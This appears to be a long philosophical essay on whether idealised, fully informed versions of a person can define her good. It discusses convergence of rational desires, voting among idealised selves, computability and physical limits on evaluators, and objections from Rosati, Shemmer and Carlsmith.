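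The defender might exclude the mixed series by requiring each evaluator to develop out of the one before, as an adult develops out of a child. An evaluator that read the novel first can't develop into one that read it second. But this requirement reintroduces path dependence, because series that began differently may then never converge.

Letting A choose the procedure herself may not work, because she might have no settled view, or might favour a procedure she would reject if she understood it better. If the theorist asks an idealised A instead, someone must first decide how to idealise her. A's endorsement of a procedure after going through it isn't enough either, since the readers of the egoist book also endorse having read it.

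### Would fully rational agents agree?

All these difficulties would disappear if reason led everyone to the same desires. Michael Smith's *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) reconsiders an argument for this conclusion that he made thirty years earlier in *The Moral Problem*. He had argued that as people reason better, their beliefs about what is desirable converge and their desires follow, so all possible ideal reasoners would agree. He included all possible reasoners because agreement among those who happen to exist could be an accident. He also held that if ideal reasoners would not agree, nobody has any reasons for action.

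A theory of A's good doesn't need agreement on this scale, because it concerns only evaluators who start from A. But if Smith's claim were true, A's idealised selves would agree with each other and with everyone else's.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, asks what rational agents would have to agree on. If they all want a good life, that agreement won't help A decide between the village and surgery. They would have to agree about more specific things, and differences in taste are the obvious obstacle, since full information is unlikely to make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla.

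Smith's solution was to treat a person's tastes as part of her circumstances. Someone who likes beer can agree that if she liked wine instead, a good wine bar nearby would give her a reason to go there. Two people with different tastes can therefore agree about what to do given each taste. Sobel considers this a strength of Smith's account. This approach doesn't extend to ideals, which a person wants to live by even in situations where she would no longer hold them. Gibbard would eat spinach if he came to like it, but he wants not to be cruel even if he came to want to be cruel.

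Smith's agreement requires rational agents to agree about which preferences are mere tastes and to share all their ideals, including personal ideals that have little to do with morality. For example, some people want to dress fashionably even in a future where they have stopped caring about fashion, while others treat fashion as a taste. A's choice may depend on a personal ideal like this, such as being someone who stays close to her parents even if she stops wanting to.

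As evidence for convergence, Smith argued that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has ended disputes that once looked hopeless. Sobel replies that much of this agreement came from bad arguments, from speakers who were persuasive for other reasons, or from audiences in no position to object. Much of it also rested on religious authority, or arose among people who already shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary. Sobel says Smith needs evidence that radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic, and that Smith hasn't provided any.

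That reply is strong against a claim about all possible agents but weaker against a claim about A. Her idealised selves share an upbringing and a vocabulary, so the agreement that ordinary people with much in common reach through argument is at least some evidence that her idealised selves would agree too.

Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, argues that correct reasoning may drive even people who start out alike further apart. Two people might begin with slightly different views on income tax. As they learn more and make their views more coherent, one could become a radical egalitarian and the other a supporter of laissez-faire. Hubin adds that when people do end up agreeing, it may be because they began with similar desires or are inclined to seek consensus. Their agreement would then be evidence about human nature rather than about reason.

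Hubin calls a new set of desires an admissible successor of an old one if a person could get from the old set to the new one by correcting her beliefs and deliberating properly. His most damaging point is that some sets almost certainly have more than one admissible successor, because there are often several equally good ways to make desires coherent. He compares this to the way different theories can fit the same observations.

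Hubin's fruit example, which he uses to ask why a tidier set of desires should be better justified, also shows how this can happen. Someone wants strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines. She could make her desires more uniform by wanting all berries and no citrus fruit, which means changing her mind about blackberries and oranges. Or she could want all five fruits, which means changing her mind about blackberries and tangerines. Both sets of desires are simple and require two changes, but only the second includes oranges and tangerines. If A's deeper desires are like this, two evaluators could start from the same A, learn the same facts and reason equally well, but still give opposite advice.

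Smith now accepts that his original argument fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each try to make their moral views as coherent as possible and take full account of each other's arguments. One ends up a utilitarian, and the other with a theory based on principles nobody could reasonably reject. To show that one of them isn't an ideal reasoner, Smith would have to show that that philosopher's starting points were bad. But he can't do this by saying that they lead to the wrong values, since the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to determine which values are right.

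Smith replaces the argument with one about the nature of agents. An agent forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them. Smith thinks agents can be better or worse as agents, just as parasites can be better or worse at living off a host. The best agents robustly do what they have most reason to do, which means they would still do it if circumstances were somewhat different. Someone who merely has well-organised desires isn't robust, because other people, or her own later self with different aims, might interfere with what she is trying to do. Smith concludes that all ideal agents must want everyone to have the capacities to learn how to achieve their ends and to satisfy their desires, and must also want not to interfere with anyone's use of these capacities.

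This argument may be circular. Smith says that agents in nearby situations who lack the desire not to interfere will control themselves, because on his account they can recognise that lack as a fault. So some of the extra robustness that is supposed to support the new standard exists because agents already act on that standard. Smith could answer that he is comparing whole theories of ideal agency and that his does better overall.

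Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that ideal agents would share two desires. They would still have to weigh these against their other desires, and they might not all do so in the same way. The argument would rule out a life that A spends imprisoning people, but it wouldn't help her choose between the village and surgery if she can live either life without interfering with anyone.

### A parliament of selves

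If A's idealised selves don't agree, they might still reach a joint decision. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed acting under moral uncertainty by imagining a parliament in which rival moral theories get seats according to how likely each is to be true. In their essay, crazy88 and a co-author adapt this idea by giving the seats to simulated versions of one person, developed from different starting times and along different paths. The members vote on A's options and can trade votes, so a member who cares intensely about one issue can give way on others.

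The parliament would provide a single answer to the problem of too many voices. It could also represent both evaluators in the story of the novel and the friendship. But the answer depends on the rules. Suppose nine members rank three lives as follows:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Village | Parish | Surgery |
| 3 | Surgery | Parish | Village |
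| 2 | Parish | Surgery | Village |

A's best life depends on which of three reasonable voting rules the parliament uses. If the life with the most first choices wins, A should live in the village. If the parliament eliminates the life with the fewest first choices and holds a run-off, the two supporters of the parish switch to surgery, which beats the village by 5 votes to 4. If the members compare the lives two at a time, the parish wins, beating the village by 5 to 4 and surgery by 6 to 3.

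Voting on which rule to use wouldn't help the members. If each member ranks the rules by the lives they lead to, the rankings of the rules have the same pattern as the table. Counting first choices, a run-off and pairwise comparison would then each select itself. Trading might break the deadlock, but it also needs rules, such as one for what happens if the members fail to reach a bargain.

The parliament may still be a useful way to find out what is good for A. crazy88 and the co-author say they would feel better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted. That seems right, since all three rules would have chosen the village if eight of the nine members had put it first. But when the result depends on the rule, a theorist who uses the parliament to define A's good makes that good depend partly on voting procedure.

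### Settling for partial agreement

Smith thought that without convergence there would be no reasons at all. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, since someone who likes chocolate ice cream and finds another flavour disgusting has a reason to choose chocolate whether or not every rational agent would share her desires. Similarly, disagreement among A's idealised selves about surgery doesn't cast doubt on what they agree about. Probably few of them want her to spend her life in pointless pain. If they all reject such a life, she would be making a mistake by choosing it, even if they disagree about which life is best.

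A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* argues that a good theory shouldn't have an answer for everything. The commenter thinks it reasonable to conclude that two lives are incomparable if some of a person's well-informed selves recommend one and some the other.

Incomparability is different from a tie. Suppose every series that starts from A settles, some with the village ahead by 2 points and others with surgery ahead by 1. A slightly better cottage, worth a tenth of a point, would put the village ahead if the two lives were exactly equal, but here the series would still disagree. Many people's hardest choices seem to be like this. Someone torn between two careers is rarely won over by an extra £50 a year.

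This defence becomes less attractive as the number of admissible series grows. Suppose that, for any pair of lives, each series independently has a 90% chance of favouring a particular one. Ten series would all agree about 35% of the time, and a hundred almost never would. Real series would agree more often, because they all start from the same person and so aren't independent. Even so, a theorist who admits every reasonable way of idealising A may be left with few verdicts. The theorist could admit only a few ways, but would then have to justify excluding the rest.

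Requiring a large majority instead of unanimity would produce more verdicts, but could make the ranking circular. Suppose ten series rank ten lives. The first series ranks them from L₁ down to L₁₀, and each of the others moves the top life in the previous ranking to the bottom. Nine of the ten series prefer L₁ to L₂, nine prefer L₂ to L₃, and so on down to L₁₀, but nine also prefer L₁₀ to L₁. A 90% majority therefore allows a circle of ten lives, and a higher threshold short of unanimity would allow a longer one. Since A has an enormous number of possible lives, only unanimity, or a threshold very close to it, rules out such circles.

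## Are there limits that no increase in power removes?

Some limits don't depend on how a mind is built or the order in which it learns. No computer, whatever its size, can answer certain questions correctly in every case, and according to one argument, no rational agent could know all its own future choices. Physics may also limit how powerful any mind can become. A defender of the asymptotic reading can't dismiss these limits as human failings, because they apply to E₁₀₀₀ as much as to E₁.

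### Lives as programs

Someone can know a set of facts without knowing what follows from them. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, imagines someone choosing between $100 and a box. She knows that the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a 1, and otherwise holds $200. This is all the information she needs, but she probably can't work out the digit. A stronger mind could do it at once, so this is an ordinary human limit.

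Other questions, such as Turing's question of which programs eventually halt, cannot be answered by any amount of calculation. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to every property that depends on a program's behaviour, not on how its code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has such a property.

Gwern, in the LessWrong commentary on Sobel's paper, uses Rice's theorem to strengthen Sobel's case. If lives are programs, being a good life is a property that some have and others lack, so no algorithm can judge them all. The reasoning goes like this:

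1. Suppose an algorithm could tell, for every program, whether it produces a good life.
2. Take any program P, and write a new program that first runs P, ignores the result, and then produces a happy life in the village.
3. If P halts, the new program produces a good life. If P runs forever, the village life never begins.
4. So the algorithm's verdict on the new program would reveal whether P halts. Since P could be any program, this contradicts Turing's proof.

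The proof applies however fast the algorithm is and however much memory it has. But it relies on a program that might run forever before the life begins, and A's life lasts about eighty years. An evaluator can simulate her life to its end and look at the result.

An evaluator with enough time can always find out whether an isolated machine with a fixed amount of memory halts. A machine with 10 bits, for example, has only 1,024 possible states, so if it runs for more than 1,024 steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Finding out could take a very long time for a larger machine, since one with 400 bits has about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ states.

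Rice's theorem could still matter if A cares about things that have no time limit. Gwern imagines a planet-destroying bomb that explodes when a particular program halts. If A only wants to live out her own life, an evaluator can run the program for as many steps as it will complete before she dies. But if she wants the planet to survive forever, the evaluator may need to know whether the program ever halts.

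Rice's theorem rules out only a single algorithm that is right about every program. For each program, some algorithm is still right, because one that always answers "halts" is right about every program that halts, and one that always answers "never halts" is right about the rest. So a series of evaluators might reach the truth about each program, although none of them knows the truth about all.

Gwern doesn't think the argument refutes full-information theories, because if questions that no algorithm can answer refuted one ethical theory, they would refute them all. The bomb poses the same problem for a utilitarian. Someone who believes in a strict duty not to switch off conscious beings might likewise be unable to check a computer's claim to be conscious.

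This reply works well for theories used as methods of decision, but less well for the constitutive reading. A utilitarian can say that building the bomb is wrong if the program halts, even if nobody can find out whether it does. On the constitutive reading, the outcome matters to A's good only through the evaluators' preferences, and evaluators who can't find out whether the planet survives may never form a settled preference. If they never do, the constitutive theorist has to say that there is no fact about which option is better for A, whereas the utilitarian just doesn't know whether building the bomb is wrong.

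The theorist can avoid this by supposing that Eₙ starts with a correct list of which of the first n programs halt. Each list is finite, so an ordinary computer could store it. But no algorithm could produce the list for every n, so the theorist has to assume that the evaluators are given knowledge that not all of them could have worked out themselves.

Gwern's suggestion that an evaluator may sometimes err also helps here. A thorough enough deception, such as a simulated world, could fool an agent with any moral theory. Sobel's arguments show at most that evaluators may go wrong. An evaluator that is allowed to err can have incomplete information and does not have to resolve the impossible cases.

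The asymptotic reading can allow such errors even if the evaluators' preferences make things good, because later evaluators set the standard for earlier ones. Every evaluator in the series can make some mistakes, as long as mistakes about any given pair of lives eventually stop.

### Right in the end, without a signal

The halting problem shows how mistakes can stop without any evaluator knowing that they have. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, studied procedures that may change their answer any finite number of times, so long as the last answer is correct. For halting, one such procedure is simple: Eₙ runs a program for n steps and answers "halts" if it has stopped by then and "never halts" otherwise.

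| Evaluator | Program that halts at step 3 | Program that halts at step 1,000,000 | Program that runs forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ | Never halts | Never halts | Never halts |
| E₁₀ | Halts | Never halts | Never halts |
| E₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ | Halts | Halts | Never halts |

All later evaluators agree with E₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ about these programs. The answer about any program changes at most once, and from some point on it is correct. But E₁₀ answers "never halts" both for the program that stops at step 1,000,000 and for the one that runs forever, and it has no sign that the first answer is wrong and the second right.

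Nobody could calculate in general how long to wait, either. If an algorithm could take any program and compute a stage after which the answer would not change, we could solve the halting problem by running the program to that stage and reading the answer. Putnam remarks that even after such a procedure has reached the truth, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

Ordinary inquiry can have the same feature. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), an ornithologist sees one black raven, conjectures that all ravens are black, and gives this up only if she sees one that isn't. She is guaranteed to end up with the right answer about the ravens she observes. But if they are all black, she may never know that her answer is right.

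The encyclopedia's harder example, about swans, is closer to the definition of "better for A". Suppose either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. An observer who has seen 100 white swans and 50 black ones can't rule out either possibility, because either group might be the exceptions. The village is better for A than surgery if all but finitely many evaluators prefer it. If the first 100 evaluators prefer the village and the next 50 prefer surgery, the change may be permanent or temporary. No finite run of verdicts proves anything about the limit, whereas a single white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black.

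An observer who keeps her first conjecture until the evidence contradicts it will therefore keep it forever. A better rule is to switch whenever more than 70% of the cases so far favour the other side. If she applies this rule to a series of evaluators that eventually settles on one life, she will end with the right one. But she may also end with one life when the evaluators alternate forever and neither life is better. She would notice no difference in her own conjecture between the two cases.

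Putnam proved exactly which questions trial and error can settle, and they don't include whether a program halts on every possible input. To make A's good depend on such a question, suppose she founds a trust that will receive petitions forever, with no time limit on answering each one. She wants every petition to be answered eventually. If the trust's workings can be as complicated as any program, then any rule for generating computer evaluators will sometimes produce a series that never settles on whether this will happen, or settles on the wrong answer. A constitutive theorist might have to accept some gaps here, but few people's good depends on anything like this.

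### An evaluator that knows its own choices

A being that knew everything would know what it was going to do. In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker argues that this makes a perfectly rational omniscient agent impossible. He starts from the philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan that "deliberation crowds out prediction" and qualifies it in two ways.

People often know what they will do because they have decided to do it, so Baker's argument concerns only knowledge with some other basis, such as brain scans, psychological laws or an oracle. And mere knowledge isn't enough to make deliberation pointless. A writer may know from experience that she won't finish a paper without a deadline, but she should still think about whether to finish it, because this time might be different. Only certainty removes that possibility. The argument then runs:

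1. An agent who is certain that she will do something, on grounds other than her own deliberation, cannot rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something.
3. An omniscient agent is certain, on grounds other than her own deliberation, of everything she will do.
4. So no agent is both perfectly rational and omniscient.

Suppose a being knows from the state of its brain and the laws of nature that it will recommend the village. It didn't become certain of this by making a decision, so it can't get rid of the certainty by deciding otherwise. It also can't rationally decide to recommend surgery while certain that it will recommend the village, so it can't choose surgery. Baker accepts that a true prediction doesn't ordinarily make an act inevitable. His conclusion depends on the agent being unable to revise the prediction.

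Some philosophers see less of a conflict between deciding and knowing. According to *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a decision is a view of one's future based on practical reasons rather than on evidence of what is likely. Perhaps an omniscient agent could know its future by deciding it. Baker would answer that such an agent also has overwhelming evidence from physics and psychology, which leaves nothing to decide. Letting the agent decide first and become omniscient afterwards doesn't help, because it would then have decided in ignorance.

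Baker argues against Smith's attempt to explain all reasons for action by what an ideal agent would do or advise. He leaves open whether the argument extends to narrower theories, such as Railton's theory of personal good or Firth's of moral obligation. A+, Railton's idealised version of a person A, seems less vulnerable to the argument because it considers what A should seek and doesn't have to decide what to do itself.

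Baker objects to a similar reply on Smith's behalf, pointing out that the advisor is an idealised version of A, the person it advises. To know everything about A, the advisor must know what A would do if she were idealised, which means knowing what it would do itself. Without this knowledge, it may have no advice in strange cases. Baker imagines that A can defeat an army of demons only by drinking a potion that makes her ideal. The advisor can't recommend the potion unless it knows whether the ideal A would fight the demons or join them.

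A's real options include no such potion. To compare the village with surgery, A+ needs to know how A, rather than A+, would behave in each life. Baker warns that it is hard to limit this ignorance to A+'s own choices, because A+ could infer them from the laws of nature and its own psychology. To stay ignorant of them, it would have to avoid drawing an obvious conclusion.

A+ might also not need to deliberate. People can be certain that they will prefer a warm bath to a cold one and still go on preferring the warm one. Baker concedes that an account like Brandt's, in which desires need only survive full information, may escape his argument. But if information changes desires without critical reflection, it is hard to see why the change is an improvement. Without such reflection, an evaluator disgusted by company could never ask itself whether to stay that way.

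The asymptotic reading offers an easier reply. Suppose Eₙ predicts its own verdict with confidence 1 − 1/n. E₁₀ is 90% sure and E₁₀₀₀ is 99.9% sure, but no evaluator in the series is certain. If only certainty excludes deliberation, every evaluator in the series can deliberate, and only the limit evaluator is impossible, like Norton's infinite sphere.

This fails if Levi is right that a deliberating agent can't assign probabilities to her own options. Hájek disagrees in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, where his example is a choice between red and white wine with dinner. His view seems more plausible, since someone who nearly always drinks red can expect to choose it again and still seriously consider white.

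*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes the weaker claim that full information about a free agent and her situation won't always be enough to predict her choice, even if she doesn't choose at random. A simple example is a machine that reads each prediction of its next move and does the opposite. An evaluator built like this could never correctly predict its own verdict, but A+ has no reason to defy predictions.

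Baker also objects to appealing to almost perfect agents. A theorist can make room for deliberation by leaving the agent slightly ignorant, slightly incoherent, or unable to control its desires by reflection. These agents might give different advice, and nothing seems to make one of them the best. The same problem arises for a series of agents, since a series with less and less ignorance may settle on different verdicts from a series with less and less incoherence.

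### The strongest evaluator physics allows

In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that our decisions can create only a finite amount of value. The physical limits they describe also apply to minds. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, nobody can reach anything more than about 14.5 billion light years away. Matter will eventually decay, leaving nothing that could think. The energy and size of a region limit how much information it can hold, and for the reachable universe the limit is about 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits. They also cite the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations, which is slightly fewer than the number of states the 400-bit machine has.

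These figures depend on current physics, which may be wrong. If there were no dark energy, the presumed cause of the acceleration, a civilisation could keep acquiring matter for much longer. Sandberg and Manheim think it unlikely that physics allows indefinite growth, because several independent parts of present theory would all have to be wrong.

An evaluator could store a record of a single human life well within these limits. The formula that gives the limit for the universe allows only about 10⁴⁵ bits in a sphere with a radius of one metre and a mass of 70 kilograms, so an exact record of A's body at one moment would take up a tiny fraction of the available storage. But if A makes a yes-or-no choice every month for forty years, she has 2⁴⁸⁰ possible lives, or about 3 × 10¹⁴⁴. An evaluator limited to Lloyd's total could not perform even one operation on each. It might still compare any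 two that someone picked out, but it couldn't find the best life by checking them all.

If the evaluators must be physically possible, the last one in the series determines what is good for A. In the earlier example, the quiet life would be better for her if the series stopped at E₄, but the adventurous life would be better in a universe that allowed E₆, even if each life were exactly the same in both universes. It is hard to believe that what is good for A depends on how fast distant galaxies are receding.

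The last evaluator is wrong about a pair only if later evaluators would have settled on a different answer. If every evaluator from E₁₀₀₀ on agrees about the village and surgery, and physics allows a million evaluators, stopping at the millionth makes no difference to that verdict. But the last evaluator may be unable to tell which of its verdicts are right, because, like the earlier evaluators, it gets no signal that a verdict is final.

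There may not be a single strongest evaluator. Physics limits the total resources but doesn't determine how to use them. A faster computer needs more energy, and a larger memory needs more matter or energy. With the same finite supply, a builder could make an evaluator that thinks longer about a few lives or one that remembers more of them. Each would be more capable than the other in some respect, and they might disagree about A.

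A defender who adds physically impossible evaluators to keep the series endless can no longer reply to Loeb that every stronger mind is just another arrangement of matter. Baker raises a related difficulty about agents who live under different natural laws. If their bodies and minds work in a radically different way, it is unclear that any of them could be the same person as someone in our world. A universe without dark energy might leave human brains much as they are, so an evaluator there could still be A. Unlimited memory would require greater changes, and at some point the defender needs a reason to think the evaluator is still A.

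### Harm to the theory and harm to its use

A constitutive theory requires the evaluators' verdicts to settle, but it doesn't require anyone to know when they have. The lack of a signal is therefore a problem only if we hope to consult the evaluators. Rice's theorem is a problem for the theory itself only if A's good depends on processes that may never end and the evaluators have to compute the outcome.

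Baker's argument is a problem for a constitutive theory that relies on a perfectly rational, omniscient being whose preferences must come from deliberation. If no such being is possible, its preferences can't make anything good. A theory that relies on ever more confident evaluators avoids this problem, provided they can deliberate while assigning probabilities to their own choices.

The physical limits prevent any evaluator from consulting more than a finite part of an endless series. This is a problem for the constitutive theory if its evaluators must be physically possible, because A's good then depends on where the series happens to stop. If the evaluators need only be conceivable, the theory avoids this problem, but its defender must explain how beings that could never exist in our universe can still be versions of A.

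## Why should a superhuman evaluator settle what is good for a human?

Even if a series of evaluators overcomes every obstacle so far and settles on surgery, A can still ask why that should make surgery good for her. Full-information theories were attractive partly because they based a person's good on her own desires, but each power a theorist adds to answer an objection makes the evaluator less like A.

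### Omniscient but otherwise normal

Firth's ideal observer has superhuman knowledge but ordinary human feelings. His list of its traits includes omniscience about non-ethical facts and "normalcy in all other respects", in the wording of a reference page from the Swiss university EPFL. The observer needs feelings because knowledge alone doesn't produce approval or disapproval.

Ordinary feelings may not survive in such a mind. Most people are horrified to see one child drown. If the observer pictures every child who has ever drowned and feels normal horror at each death, the total would overwhelm it. If it feels much less, it no longer reacts as a normal person would. Hope, surprise and curiosity would disappear, since they depend on not knowing something. Firth's requirements are still consistent, because the observer need only be normal in the "other respects" that omniscience leaves unchanged.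 But there may be very few of these, and all the observer's verdicts depend on them.

Ben-Moshe thinks Firth idealises the observer so far that it loses touch with human sensibilities, which makes it unclear why its decisions should bind or motivate anyone. He prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator. As people learn to see themselves through their neighbours' eyes, they discover that neighbours can be misinformed or have something to gain, so they imagine a bystander who is well informed and has nothing to gain. They imagine this spectator because they want to deserve praise as well as receive it, so they already care what it would think.

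A spectator with human limits can still condemn a whole society. In a slaveholding town, a bystander who applied the local standards fairly might consider only the slaveholders' interests. Ben-Moshe describes a second stage, in which the spectator stops representing any particular society and considers everyone an act affects. This requires more impartiality but not omniscience.

Differences between the evaluator and the person are a greater problem for theories of personal good than for theories of right and wrong. Cruelty may be wrong even for someone who could never care about it, but it is stranger to call something good for a woman if nothing about it could ever matter to her. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle suspects that theorists overlook this because they treat desire like belief. The ideal conditions for forming beliefs can remove whatever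 is peculiar to one person's point of view, because what is true is true for everyone. But a theory of well-being has to keep some of what is peculiar to a person, because what benefits her may not benefit someone else.

### What a person can care about

Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that full-information theories break this connection. Her requirement is fairly weak. As Shemmer reports it, a person need not already want the thing that is good for her, but the news that she would want it under ideal conditions must have some pull on her. Norlin adds that Rosati has in mind a person in ordinary good conditions, free of emotional distress and aware of the information available. The argument can be set out as follows:

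1. Something is good for a person only if, in ordinary good conditions, she would care about the fact that makes it good for her.
2. On a full-information theory, that fact is that her fully informed self would want it for her.
3. A person may not care what her fully informed self would want, because that self has feelings she lacks.
4. So a full-information theory can call something good for a person when it isn't.

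In one of Rosati's examples, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor must empathise with the friends to understand how much this hurts them, and may then want her to stop. But the woman herself has no empathy, so she may not care what the advisor wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of himself wants him to order chocolate pie.

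Norlin treats the third step as an empirical question and doesn't try to answer it. The answer probably varies. If the woman wants to keep her friends, she has a reason to listen to an advisor who can see that she is losing them. If she doesn't mind losing them, it is hard to see what the advisor could say that would matter to her. The philosopher Mark Johnston, whom Noggle quotes, thought that a person could respond to an ideal observer's verdict with "So what?" without showing contempt for reason or value.

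Defenders sometimes reply that the ideal observer is only a metaphor for a person's corrected desires. Noggle answers that the theory would still make that person's well-being depend on the desires of imaginary people very unlike her. His answer also applies to the asymptotic reading, which removes the perfect being at the end of the series. A's good would still depend on E₁₀₀₀ and its successors, whose concerns may be just as foreign to her.

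Rosati isn't sure how much the difference between a person and her informed self matters. She doesn't think the two must be the same person in the ordinary sense, though someone might say that her informed self is "not really her". It may be enough that the informed standpoint addresses the concerns that made the person seek it. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) describes one such concern, the hope of judging our options well by knowing what each life would be like. Someone who has lain awake wondering what the religious life would be like has a reason to care what an informed version of herself thinks of it. But becoming informed could also give that version traits the person finds repugnant, and Rosati thinks its verdicts might then lose their authority.

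### The labourer and his advisor

Shemmer illustrates the gap between a person and his informed self with the example of an uneducated labourer. The labourer's informed self has learned mathematics, discovered the joy of proving difficult theorems, and now wants to work on a hard mathematical problem. That desire seems to have little to do with what would make the labourer's life good.

Railton's advice formulation is meant to deal with such cases, since the advice has to suit the labourer's actual abilities and circumstances. The advisor might want to study theorems himself but recommend better pay and more rest for the labourer. If the labourer had a gift for mathematics and could attend evening classes, the advisor might recommend those instead, which could be excellent advice even if the labourer had never thought of it.

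Shemmer objects that this formulation doesn't say how the advisor should turn his own desires into advice. A man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that shows only what the man wants. Similarly, if an informed self wants leisure for himself and hard work for the labourer, we shouldn't conclude that hard work is good for the labourer. Theorists assume that the informed self would have some goodwill towards his less informed counterpart, but his goals have changed, and instrumental rationality only makes him good at pursuing the new ones.

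Shemmer points out that the obvious solution, requiring the advisor to be benevolent, would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means trying to promote someone's well-being, which the theory is supposed to define. He sees a similar problem with an advisor who recommends everything he wants for himself except what the labourer wouldn't enjoy, because a desire-based theory is also supposed to explain what enjoyment is.

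Shemmer therefore requires that the advisor be able to justify the advice to the person, or at least to someone that person could reasonably trust. Suppose a man is about to drink petrol, thinking it is gin. His advisor can point to evidence that it is petrol, and the man already wants to stay alive. But suppose the only ice cream he has ever eaten is chocolate, and his advisor has discovered that vanilla is better. Shemmer thinks the advisor can't justify recommending vanilla, because nothing connects it to any desire he already has.

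That result is hard to accept, and a defender can probably avoid it. Most people already want to try things they would enjoy, and the advisor knows that the man would enjoy vanilla. Shemmer calls this reply circular because desire-based theories explain pleasure in terms of desire. But a theorist can base a person's good on desire without explaining pleasure that way. If pleasure is simply a feeling, and the man wants more of it, then vanilla is connected to one of his desires.

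Another of Shemmer's examples is harder to answer. A gay man's informed self has tried a relationship with a woman, and now finds homosexuality disgusting. He doesn't recommend marrying a woman, because he knows it wouldn't suit the man as he is, but he does want the man to start changing his desires. He says the man has felt the same delight and disgust before, about other things, and would like to repeat the delight and avoid the disgust. Nobody else can check this, and if the informed self is wrong about the resemblance, his advice serves only his own new tastes. Even if he is right, it is hard to believe that the man would be better off following the advice.

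The labourer's case is therefore a good objection to asking what the informed self wants for himself, but not to the advice formulation. The gay man's case is an objection to both, because the advisor adjusts his advice to the man's situation and still gives bad advice.

### Ideals and the wish to be different

Rosati argued that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Someone may hold a personal ideal that conflicts with those motives. Beaulieu tries to answer Rosati by counting a person's ideals as part of her motivational system, and so as part of the actual person.

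Beaulieu's reply helps in many cases. Suppose the woman who criticises her friends lacks empathy but wishes she were kinder. An advisor who has empathy is closer to the person she wants to be, so she has a reason to follow his advice that the man who hates chocolate doesn't have to follow the chocolate-lover's. The reply also explains why people often welcome advice from someone with better judgement than their own. It doesn't help if the woman has no wish to be kinder, or if her ideal is to say exactly what she thinks.

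Beaulieu also argues that becoming fully informed changes a person's motives for the better. Some changes clearly are improvements. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines wanting a man hanged and then learning that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. Anyone would be glad to lose that desire, and could explain why by appealing to what they already cared about. It is less obvious that A's motives improve if, after a trillion lives, she no longer cares about her parents. The evaluator may think they do, but it judges by the motives it has acquired. The change is probably for the worse by the standard of A's present motives.

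Tupa argues that idealised versions of a person can satisfy Rosati's condition. Whether this answers Rosati depends on who has to care. If it is enough for the idealised version to care, a theory can easily meet the condition, since an evaluator presumably cares about what it wants. But the condition would then not protect the labourer. If A herself has to care, the theory meets the condition only when the evaluator's verdict connects with something that already matters to her, such as an ideal, a worry or a general wish to be less ignorant.

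The best hope for a defender of idealised evaluators may be a person's general wish to know what she would choose if she understood everything, because that wish isn't tied to any particular way of life. Someone who has it has already given the evaluator some authority. But few people intend to accept whatever the evaluator chooses. If a woman asked a wise friend for advice about her marriage and was told to spend her life counting sand, she would start to doubt the friend's wisdom.

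### A self the size of a galaxy

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to picture the evaluator literally. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, because he thinks a being with full information would be more like a god than a person. Theorists often write as if a few modest improvements could give an ordinary person full information.

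This being shows Carlsmith its ideal world, where patterns of light bounce between tiny, mirror-like machines, computing something humans have no concept for. The being says it is a bit like happiness, and compares it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, the being says the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith can create either this world or one of happy puppies playing in the grass, and he feels drawn to the puppies. The being tells him that choosing them would be "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity".

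Carlsmith's inability to understand the machines isn't much of an objection by itself. A toddler can't understand why she needs an injection, but her parents may be right that she does. Her parents, however, are protecting her from illness, which she would hate. If the machines were a way of making puppies happy, Carlsmith could likewise trust the being's choice of method. But the being values them for their own sake, and he can't connect them with anything he cares about.

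Carlsmith observes that if a person's values were written down in her mind, a theorist could increase her knowledge and intelligence while leaving those values alone. Human values are too tangled for that, and on the constitutive reading they are whatever the idealisation produces. With no separate record of Carlsmith's values, the theorist can't test whether the galaxy-sized being has kept them. Carlsmith would value the machines if he became this being, but he would also value paperclips if a procedure brainwashed him into loving them, and he might approve of the procedure afterwards, like the readers of the book that turns people into egoists.

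This argument shows that "you would agree if you were me" isn't a good enough reason to believe the being, but it doesn't show that the being is wrong. The being might have discovered something valuable that humans can't perceive, though only on the tracking reading, since on the constitutive reading there is nothing to discover. If the tracking reading is right, Carlsmith could look for evidence that the being is reliable in matters he does understand.

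A theorist concerned only with personal good could set aside the choice between machines and puppies, since it is about the whole world, but the problem also arises for a single person's life. Suppose E₁₀₀₀ wants A to spend her life arranging pebbles in patterns whose point no human can grasp. She would find it dull, and it would serve none of her ideals. If every later evaluator agrees, this is by definition the best life for her, although it does nothing she could ever appreciate.

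### The idealised ant and dog

Carlsmith also asks what an ant or a rock would value if it had full information. He compares such questions to asking whether he would be rotten if he were an egg. If someone has to decide whether to put down an old dog, it seems strange to consult a godlike being that used to be the dog. Carlsmith asks why humans should be different, and admits that this "isn't really a precise objection".

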